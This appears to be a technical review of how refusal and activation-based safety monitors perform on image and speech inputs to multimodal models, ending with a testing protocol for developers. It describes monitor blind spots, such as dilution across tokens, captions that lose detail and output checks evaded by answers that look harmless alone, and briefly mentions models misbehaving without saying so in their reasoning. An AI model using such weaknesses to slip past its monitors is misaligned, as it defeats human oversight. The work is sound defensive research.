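The closest evidence comes from SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday safety situations involving images. MMALIGNER raised the average refusal rate on it from 23.8% to 75.0%, although its training data contained no SaLAD examples. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for cases where the text and image were both harmless. The rates for individual models are again multiples of 5%, so the sample was probably small.

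None of the methods would obviously solve the cleaning example. TGA would make the photograph more like a caption naming the two products, but the backbone would still have to detect the danger of mixing them. MARS would act only if the combination moved the activation to the refusing side. *Compositional Unalignment* found directions that detected combined harm almost perfectly but didn't control refusal, so MARS might have no effect even if the model detected the danger. MMALIGNER could include such requests in its training data, but it would push the model towards refusing them, when a clear warning not to mix the products would be more useful.

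## Can monitors catch what refusal misses?

Developers can also leave the model as it is and add a monitor, a separate check that scores each request or answer and stops the response if the score is too high. Monitors catch many harmful requests that models answer, and Anthropic and Google both use monitors that are based on a model's activations and need little compute. But the published tests of those two systems mostly cover text, and a monitor trained on text can fail on pictures or speech for the same reason refusal does.

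A monitor can succeed where refusal fails because it only needs information about harm to be present in the activations it uses. To cause a refusal, that information has to reach the decision token and change the first word of the answer.

A monitor helps less if it misses the same harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor misses 10 of the 100. About 4 requests get past both if the failures are unrelated, but all 10 do if the monitor misses only requests that the model answers. The most useful test of a monitor therefore uses harmful requests that the model has answered.

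### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on their finding that text models often represent a request as harmful even when they answer it. It works in three steps:

1. Collect harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, and average each group's activations at the last token of the instruction.
2. Record the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of a new request at the same position and compare it with the two averages.
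3. If it is closer to the harmful average, treat the request as harmful and, for example, cut off the response.

When they compared token positions, Zhao and colleagues measured closeness as a difference between cosine similarities, averaged over the middle layers:

$$b = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The natural threshold is zero. A request with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so it counts as harmful whether or not the model would refuse it.

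The tests included disguised requests that the models had failed to refuse. In Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of requests disguised with persuasive arguments, while the separate classifier Llama Guard 3 8B caught 17.8%. Latent Guard's advantage was smaller or absent on other kinds of request. The monitor could still work after someone trains a model not to refuse, because such training barely changes the harm signal.

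Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary between categories of risk, so a single average of harmful inputs may fit an unfamiliar category poorly. Latent Guard uses the token position where Chang and colleagues found harm directions that mostly tracked how a sentence ended.

When a prompt includes a picture, the last token of the instruction usually belongs to the typed question, so Latent Guard could detect a harmful picture only if attention had carried information about the harm to that token. Asking the same question about harmful and harmless pictures would test this well, because the prompts would end with the same tokens.

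### HiddenDetect

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for vision-language models. They collected words that models use when refusing harmful requests with images, then added related words that scored highly inside the network. The list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous", so it mixes words about refusal with words about harm.

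At each layer $l$, the method converts the activation at the last token of the prompt into a score for every vocabulary entry. If $\mathbf{z}_l$ holds these scores and $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector with 1 for the listed words and 0 for all others, the layer's refusal score is

$$F_l = \cos(\mathbf{z}_l, \mathbf{v}).$$

To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues used six harmful and six harmless prompts, four of each with images. They measured how much higher $F_l$ was for the harmful prompts at each layer, and kept the layers from the first to the last at which this gap was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, that gave layers 16 to 29. The monitor's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across this range, and the monitor flags prompts that score above a threshold chosen by developers. For example, if $F_l$ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 over three layers, the area is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and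 a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would flag the prompt.

The table shows the results as AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | XSTest, text | FigTxt, text | MM-SafetyBench, images | FigImg, images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

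GPT-4V, used as an external judge for LLaVA, scored 0.854 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.721 on FigImg. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) refused only 4% of the MM-SafetyBench requests with images, so the model would probably have answered most of the harmful requests that HiddenDetect flagged.

The score of 0.997 still overstates the monitor's performance. The harmless image inputs came from MM-Vet, a general benchmark of visual skills, while the harmful ones used a few stock instructions. Two of the six harmful prompts used to choose the layers had the same stock wording as MM-SafetyBench. XSTest is a stricter test because its harmless prompts sound dangerous, but it has no images.

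The choice of layers matters because the refusal signal can fade before the final layer. In LLaVA, harmful and harmless inputs were furthest apart around layers 22 to 24, but by the final layer many harmful inputs scored lower than harmless ones. Leaving out the selected layers reduced AUROC on FigImg from 0.830 to 0.502. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues also argue for using internal layers, since guard models usually rely on the last one.

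Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked later and was weaker for disguised requests, especially those with generated images. HiddenDetect can pick up a signal that is too weak or too brief to cause a refusal, but there is no signal to detect if the model never represents the image as harmful.

### Turning pictures and speech into text

An external monitor does not need the model's activations, so it works with closed models. It can transcribe a recording or caption a picture, then pass the words to a text classifier, which makes use of the large amount of safety data that exists for text. Converting the input to text can help a great deal. The models that Xu, Pang and colleagues tested avoided toxic responses far more often with captions than with the pictures themselves.

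But a transcript leaves out who is speaking and how. If a child and an adult ask the same question about a power drill, their transcripts are identical. Gemini-3-Pro handled such questions much more safely when the prompt said that the speaker was a child. A filter that added the speaker's apparent age to the transcript might therefore do better than one that passed on only the words, although it would sometimes get the age wrong.

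Captions lose information in a similar way. "Two bottles on a shelf" is an accurate caption for the photograph of cleaning products, but it omits the labels that show they are dangerous to mix. The captioning model could use the user's question to look for relevant details, but it would then need to write a new caption for every question.

Even with perfect captions, a monitor can miss harm if it checks the picture and the text separately. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark in which the image and its text are each harmless and only the combination causes harm, so two separate filters would let both through. The study also found that training detectors on labelled examples improved their performance on similar data, but the gains transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. It proposes rewarding a detector for finding the evidence in each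 input and connecting it, as well as for the final verdict.

### Checking the answer

A classifier that checks the model's output can work the same way however the request arrived, because instructions for making a weapon look the same whether the user typed the question or sent a photograph. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, which checked both the request and the answer as the model wrote it. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it required 23.7% more computation.

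Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the output check with answers that looked harmless without the request. Pictures can cause the same problem even when nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, "Pour the bottle on the left into the one on the right" looks harmless without a picture of the bottles. An output classifier is therefore independent of the input channel only when the answer makes sense by itself.

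Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but two is a small number and the systems protected different models. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run. If a request included a picture, the classifier would have to process the image or a caption, so it would again depend on the input channel.

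### Probes at Anthropic and Google

Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues' probe gives each token a score

$$z_t = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}_t + b,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. In training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token would not be enough to flag a conversation. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

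In the system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$, so a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25. This combination worked better than two separate classifiers combined, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than a second classifier's were.

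*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google uses in Gemini. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to a language model.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
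| Misuse covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the probe checks | Request and answer | Request only |
| Share sent to a language model | About 5.5% of real traffic | About 8% in tests |
| Cost | Whole system about 1/40 of the exchange classifier | Probe alone under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier |
| Results | 0.05% of real traffic flagged, one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | Probe about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lower error when combined with it |

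The 0.05% figure shows that Anthropic's system rarely interrupts users, but it doesn't measure how much harmful traffic the system misses. The gain from combining Google's probe with a language model is uncertain because the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Even on text alone, Google's probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, partly because averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 8 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.91 and the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score instead. Images could cause similar dilution, since one picture can add hundreds of tokens to a short question.

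Cunningham and colleagues' main results don't separate images or speech from text. Google's test sets cover long prompts, conversations with several turns, known attacks and automated attacks, but not images or speech. The two accounts are therefore good evidence that activation probes are practical, but not that they work on new input channels. Anthropic's design may have an advantage on these inputs because its probe also checks the answer. Even if the request is a picture, the answer is text tokens like those in the probe's training data. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal often returns while a model is writing.

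Anthropic also uses monitors that translate activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't directly ensure that the description is true.

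Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Its main concern is misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, rather than harmful pictures. The same tools might show whether a model represents a picture as harmful, but researchers would first have to check the tools' descriptions against pictures with known content.

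### Does a probe trained on text work on other inputs?

A probe trained on text can fail on images in two ways. Images may shift every score by the same amount, which developers can correct by scoring some harmless images and moving the threshold. The probe may also give harmful and harmless images the same scores, in which case no threshold will separate them.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows that thresholds can fail even without a new input channel. At the default threshold, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. The probes did detect more than vocabulary, scoring 0.878 to 0.931 AUROC on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the words.

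*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes only on English and tested them on other languages. The probes did worse in languages with less training data, but this appeared only when the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones. Tests of image monitors that use everyday photographs as the harmless examples could hide the same weakness.

The most direct evidence on images is discouraging, though old. Zou and colleagues' text probe did much worse on requests with images, and training on such requests helped only slightly, so changing its detection threshold would probably not have been enough.

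*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Harmful text reliably activated refusal-related computation, but risky combinations of image and text often did not. Adding a direction computed from harmful text shifted the models towards refusing these combinations and had less effect on harmless inputs. Steering helps because it supplies the missing signal. A monitor that checks for the same signal would miss many of these requests, because the signal is weak when the model fails to refuse.

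Speech is more promising, at least when it repeats what someone could have typed. Foo and Lee found that text and speech refusal directions were similar in Qwen2.5-Omni and that each could control refusal of the other kind of input. *OmniGuard* (2025) also reports strong transfer between text, images, video and audio in a separate guard model trained on some kinds of input and tested on others. Leaving text out of training made the guard worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts, so training on text had helped it with speech. A simple probe might not transfer as well as this guard, which was a whole model trained for the task.

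### Detection without control

A probe can also classify an input correctly without using the image. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort inputs into harmless, openly toxic and implicitly toxic, where implicit toxicity depends on combining image and text. In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe was 88.2% accurate on groups of examples held out from training. But for implicitly toxic inputs, the average probability it gave the correct label was 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it, so it was probably relying on patterns in the text.

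In LlavaGuard, a model built to classify unsafe images, a similar probe fell from 91.3% on a random split to 33.4% on held-out groups, about what guessing would give if the three classes were equally common. Park and colleagues got better results by isolating what the combination adds:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{both}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

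If the three activations are (5,3), (3,1) and (1,2) and the harmless average is (1,1), then $\mathbf{r}$ is (2,1). A probe trained on this remainder was 98.4% accurate on LlavaGuard's held-out groups, and the average probability it assigned to implicit toxicity fell from 0.862 to 0.017 when the researchers removed the image. The same method was only 64.2% accurate in Qwen3.5. It would also take a lot of computation as a monitor, because it needs three runs of the model for each request.

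Park and colleagues then edited sparse-autoencoder features to test whether they could control the signals they could detect. In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the relevant features lowered a classifier's probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. Some edits did this without changing how the classifier labeled harmless inputs, but the model's actual answers improved only modestly. In Qwen3.5, the probe was accurate, but they found no edit that reliably removed the signal without affecting harmless inputs.

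A signal may therefore classify requests well without giving developers a way to make the model refuse. A monitor doesn't need to make the model refuse, because software outside the model can stop the answer. But the question about cleaning products requires a warning, and to give one, the system would have to pass the request to a model that can recognise and explain the danger.

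## What should be tested before an input channel is added?

Before adding an input channel, a developer needs to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests that arrive through it and, if not, why. Counting refusals shows whether the model refuses, but explaining a failure requires comparing the results with those for typed text, checking what the model understood, and usually examining the network's internals. The six steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order is a matter of judgement, but most of the steps come from experiments that researchers have already run.

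### 1. Repeat the typed tests

The developer should send the same typed requests, with no image or sound, to the backbone before multimodal training and to the finished model. Vision training barely changed how the models of Xu, Pang and colleagues responded to captions, but Bagel and Tar-7B became much less likely to refuse typed requests. The requests should include harmless ones that sound dangerous. Both tests should use the same chat template, because template tokens affect refusal.

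Suppose a model refuses 95% of typed requests before image input is added. The finished model refuses 70% of them when typed and 65% when shown as images. Of the 30 points lost, 25 are lost on typed requests and only 5 more when the input changes from text to image, so most of the repair is needed in text.

### 2. Send matched requests through each channel

A spoken version of a typed request can be a recording of the same words, but someone has to check that an image version asks for the same thing. Zhang and colleagues had two models compare the image and typed versions, and included harmless pairs as well as harmful ones. A stricter check would be to have a person describe the image version before seeing the typed one.

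In an invented example, a developer sends a model 400 harmful requests, each as text and as an image:

| | Refuses the image | Answers the image | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses the text | 328 | 40 | 368 |
| Answers the text | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The model refuses 92% of the typed versions and 85% of the image versions, a gap of 7 points. The gap depends only on the requests that the model treats differently. If it refuses $b$ requests only as text and $c$ only as images, out of $n$, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

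$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{52-\frac{28^2}{400}} \approx 0.0177.$$

The 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 1.77, or about 3.5 to 10.5 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 2.6 to 11.4. If the channel made no difference, each of the 52 changed responses would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 12 would happen about once in 8,000 tests.

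The interval assumes that the requests are independent, so it would be too narrow if the developer wrote ten versions of each of 40 requests. An average can also hide a serious problem in one category. If the whole net loss of 28 refusals came from 80 requests about weapons, the gap for weapons would be 35 percentage points.

Before they see the results, developers should decide how large a gap they will accept. If the limit is 5 points, this model hasn't met it. A gap of 3 points with an interval from −1 to 7 wouldn't meet it convincingly either, because the interval extends above 5.

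The scoring method also needs to stay fixed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* uses both a judge model and phrase matching to measure how much refusals dropped when safety neurons were silenced. Depending on the model, the drop measured by the judge was between 0.09 and 1.88 times the drop measured by phrase matching. The study uses the same judge throughout, which makes comparisons within a model fairer, but the judge's biases could still shift the absolute rates.

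Some changes will be random, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The developer could send each version five times and study only requests that the model refuses at least four times as text and at most once as an image. If 30 of the 40 lost refusals pass this test, the developer would try to explain those 30 in the later steps.

### 3. Vary the text and the image separately

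A matched pair shows that refusal changed, but not whether the picture's content, the presence of any image or the new wording caused the change. Blank and harmless images help to separate these causes, as results from VISAFE-EVAL show. The table gives refusal rates for two models when the typed question stated the harm.

| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90.7% | 85.6% |
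| Blank | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Harmless photograph | 90.9% | 99.3% |
| Harmful picture | 76.9% | 95.6% |

In Qwen2.5-VL, a harmless photograph did not change refusal but a harmful picture lowered it, so the content of the picture mattered. In Qwen3-VL-2B, every image raised refusal, even a blank one. Without testing blank and harmless images, the developer would see refusal fall in one model and rise in the other but would not know why.

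The test also needs harmless questions, some paired with harmful pictures and some with harmless pictures. The best harmless questions closely resemble harmful questions, since ordinary benchmarks can miss severe over-refusal.

When harm comes from a combination of inputs, the developer can compare the model's response to the combined input with its response to a typed version that spells out the danger. If the model warns against mixing two cleaning products named in text but encourages mixing them when they appear in a photograph, it has probably failed to combine the photograph with the question. The test should count a clear warning as a success, even though it isn't a refusal.

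Some harms can't arise from typed input alone. The defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues isn't meant to cover risks that exist only in the picture. In speech, one example is a request to identify a stranger by voice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), an early version of the model correctly refused such requests 83% of the time and the released version 98%. OpenAI also tested requests that the model should answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, and accuracy on those rose from 70% to 83%. Developers have to write tests like these for each new channel, because typed safety tests won't include them.

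### 4. Check comprehension apart from refusal

The developer can check whether the model understands an image or recording by asking a harmless question about its content in a separate conversation. In the invented example, suppose the model misreads 6 of the 30 images. Those 6 still matter, because a better encoder might later let the model read them and give harmful answers.

Testers can also check whether the model's answers are relevant, because a model that gives a relevant answer has usually understood the request. It may still not have represented the request as harmful, as may have happened with the videos in *V-DEAL*.

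### 5. Measure activations against a neutral baseline

The developer now needs to compute a harm direction and a refusal direction. Typed requests are the practical source for both, because a model may refuse too few images to give a reliable average.

The developer should check the directions on text before applying them to images. When choosing a layer, D'Incà and colleagues computed the refusal direction from two sets of typed requests and measured the cosine similarity between the two results. They also checked whether new typed requests fell closer to the correct group's average. A direction that fails these checks on text will be of little use for studying images. The developer should also confirm that ablating the refusal direction stops the same model from refusing typed requests.

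Before interpreting how far an image lies in the direction of refusal, the developer should subtract a neutral average, such as the average for randomly coloured images. The developer should also compare the distance between harmful and harmless images with the distance between harmful and harmless text. If the distance is much smaller for images, moving a threshold won't be enough. For speech, recordings of silence or noise might provide a neutral average, but the developer would need to test this separately.

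### 6. Confirm the cause by patching

The most useful patch copies the harm value from the typed run into the image run. If the model then refuses, it probably did not detect the harm, or attention did not carry that information forward from the image. If the harm value was already high in the image run, the developer can patch the refusal value instead.

Suppose the harm patch restores refusal for 15 of the 24 requests the model understood. For another 7, the harm value was already as high as in text, and patching the refusal value restores refusal. Neither patch works for the remaining 2.

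Each patch needs a random control and a check that the model still works normally. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the patched activations kept more than 99.5% of their original length on average, so the patches didn't push them to extreme values. In the same study, removing 500 text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusal by 27 points but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1,083%. The model was barely working by then, so the drop in refusal is weak evidence about safety.

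### Choosing a remedy

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers need to reactivate the refusal mechanism if it still works and rebuild it if it doesn't. The tests can distinguish more than these two cases.

| Test result | Remedy to try first | Support for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses fewer typed requests after multimodal training | Repeat safety training, including typed requests | Tests can show the loss directly, but the remedy is a judgement |
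| The model misreads the input or misses its harm | Better alignment with text, or training data that include harmful images or recordings | Partly supported |
| The model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | Recalibrate activations or weights | Experiments support the remedy, but not the need for this diagnosis |
| The model misses harm that comes from a combination | Train on joint examples, with matched harmless combinations | Mostly judgement |

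The evidence is strongest for recalibration, because several methods greatly increased refusal of harmful images. But their success doesn't confirm the explanation for why the models failed to refuse, because pushing a model towards refusal can work even if that explanation is wrong.

In the invented example, recalibration might therefore restore refusal for the 15 requests where the model failed to detect the harm, as well as for the other 7, and it would take less work than collecting new data. But if the model represents harmful and harmless images similarly, a correction large enough to make it refuse the harmful ones could also make it refuse the harmless ones. Training the model to tell them apart seems better for those 15, although no study has compared the two remedies after sorting failures in this way.

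The *V-DEAL* results suggest that better comprehension alone may not help either. Text-guided alignment has more direct support. Joint examples may not always be necessary for combinations, since MMALIGNER's gains carried over to the everyday situations in SaLAD. They would still help teach the model when to warn and when to refuse.

After any repair, the developer should repeat the first three steps with new requests, because the model may have learned only the examples used to repair it.

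### What laboratories report before release

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, a model trained end to end on text, images and audio, includes a comparison much like step 2. OpenAI converted its typed safety tests to synthetic speech and scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the typed tests and 93% of the spoken ones, and avoided over-refusal in 81% and 82% respectively. OpenAI reports only averages, so readers can't see how many results changed in each direction when the requests were spoken.

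OpenAI also tried 27 varied English voices and three of its own, and found no difference in refusal behaviour between them. It warned that synthetic speech might not represent users' intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. More than 100 outside testers looked for problems in four phases, starting with an early version that accepted audio and text and ending with the phone app, which accepted live audio and video.

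By July 2026, OpenAI was testing voice models on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, as well as on synthetic speech. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) uses both to compare new models with the ones they replaced. The table shows some of the safety scores for GPT-Live-1, the larger new model. The best possible score is 1.

| Category | Real recordings, old → new | Synthetic speech, old → new |
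|---|---:|---:|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, the new model did much better with synthetic speech and slightly worse with real recordings. OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. It explains that the real recordings often had longer histories, more ambiguous context and users who kept pushing the model towards unsafe answers. A developer who tested only with synthetic speech would have missed this possible problem.

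The comparison probably favours the new models, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old ones handled poorly. The card also says that OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating responses, but it doesn't make clear whether the model received the sound or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test couldn't measure the effect of a speaker's voice. The published scores include no baseline for typed input, so they measure progress between voice models but not the gap between speech and text.

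Outside and internal testers also examined the GPT-Live models with the surrounding safeguards switched off. The tests included childlike voices, impersonation and altered audio. They began before any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline for measuring the training's effect. At that stage, the models' responses to some kinds of request, including voice cloning, already met OpenAI's policies, so the company could concentrate on others, such as self-harm.

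OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images, including tests run without the surrounding safeguards. It reports general improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google reports text and image safety separately, also relative to an earlier model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, the safety score, where lower is better, fell by 1.18 percentage points for text and by 21.7 for images. Testing only text would have missed the much larger improvement for images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports changes of −0.4 points for text and zero for images, but a rise of 5.4 points across languages. A change of zero could mean that both versions did well or that both did badly, so these figures don't show the size of the gap between channels.

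### When to test again

Laboratories already treat some channels as separate products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new card for GPT-Live-1.1, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for Gemini 3.8 Audio and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Smaller changes to how inputs enter a model can also affect refusal, though the reasons for retesting after such changes come more from how the architecture works than from direct experiments.

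A new encoder changes the vectors that the backbone receives, even if the picture and the backbone stay the same. A new connector can do the same. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found that training a connector was enough to suppress reasoning in a frozen backbone. Compression changes how much detail survives and how many tokens represent it. With patches of 48 by 48 pixels, a 960-by-960 image produces 400 patches, and halving its width and height reduces that to 100. Small writing might become unreadable, and the model might refuse less because the harmful words are no longer legible. Audio compression could remove a child's voice in the background.

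*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* scaled every image so that its longest side was 1,024 pixels, to limit differences in token counts between models. Its refusal rates were measured at that size and might differ in a product that shrinks images further.

After such a change, the developer should repeat steps 2 to 4 and recalculate the neutral average and any thresholds based on it. If the backbone's weights, template and software are unchanged, the model should respond to typed requests without images as it did before, so the developer can skip step 1.

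### What outsiders can check

People outside a company can do steps 2 to 4 through an ordinary interface, as Zhang and colleagues did in part with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. They usually can't compare a closed model with its backbone from before multimodal training, but they can track its refusals of typed requests from one version to the next. With an open-weight model, they can also measure and patch activations.

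Outsiders often test a whole product, whereas the laboratories tested some of these models without their safeguards. OpenAI ran a classifier on transcripts of GPT-4o's audio conversations and blocked some answers, so an outsider who receives no answer may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. This matters little for judging the product's safety, but it can make it hard to tell whether refusal carried over to speech.

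Without access to a model's activations, outsiders also can't reliably tell whether it failed to detect harm or detected it and answered anyway. They can ask the model separately whether a request and its picture are dangerous together. If it answers yes, it can detect the danger when asked, but it may not have done so while answering the original request.

Outsiders should record the date, model version and image size, since a provider could change how it processes images without changing the model's name. They should also publish all four counts from the paired table, because the interval for the difference between two refusal rates can't be calculated from the rates alone. In the invented example, rates of 92% and 85% could give an interval as narrow as 4.5 to 9.5 points or as wide as 2.4 to 11.6, depending on how many requests changed in each direction.
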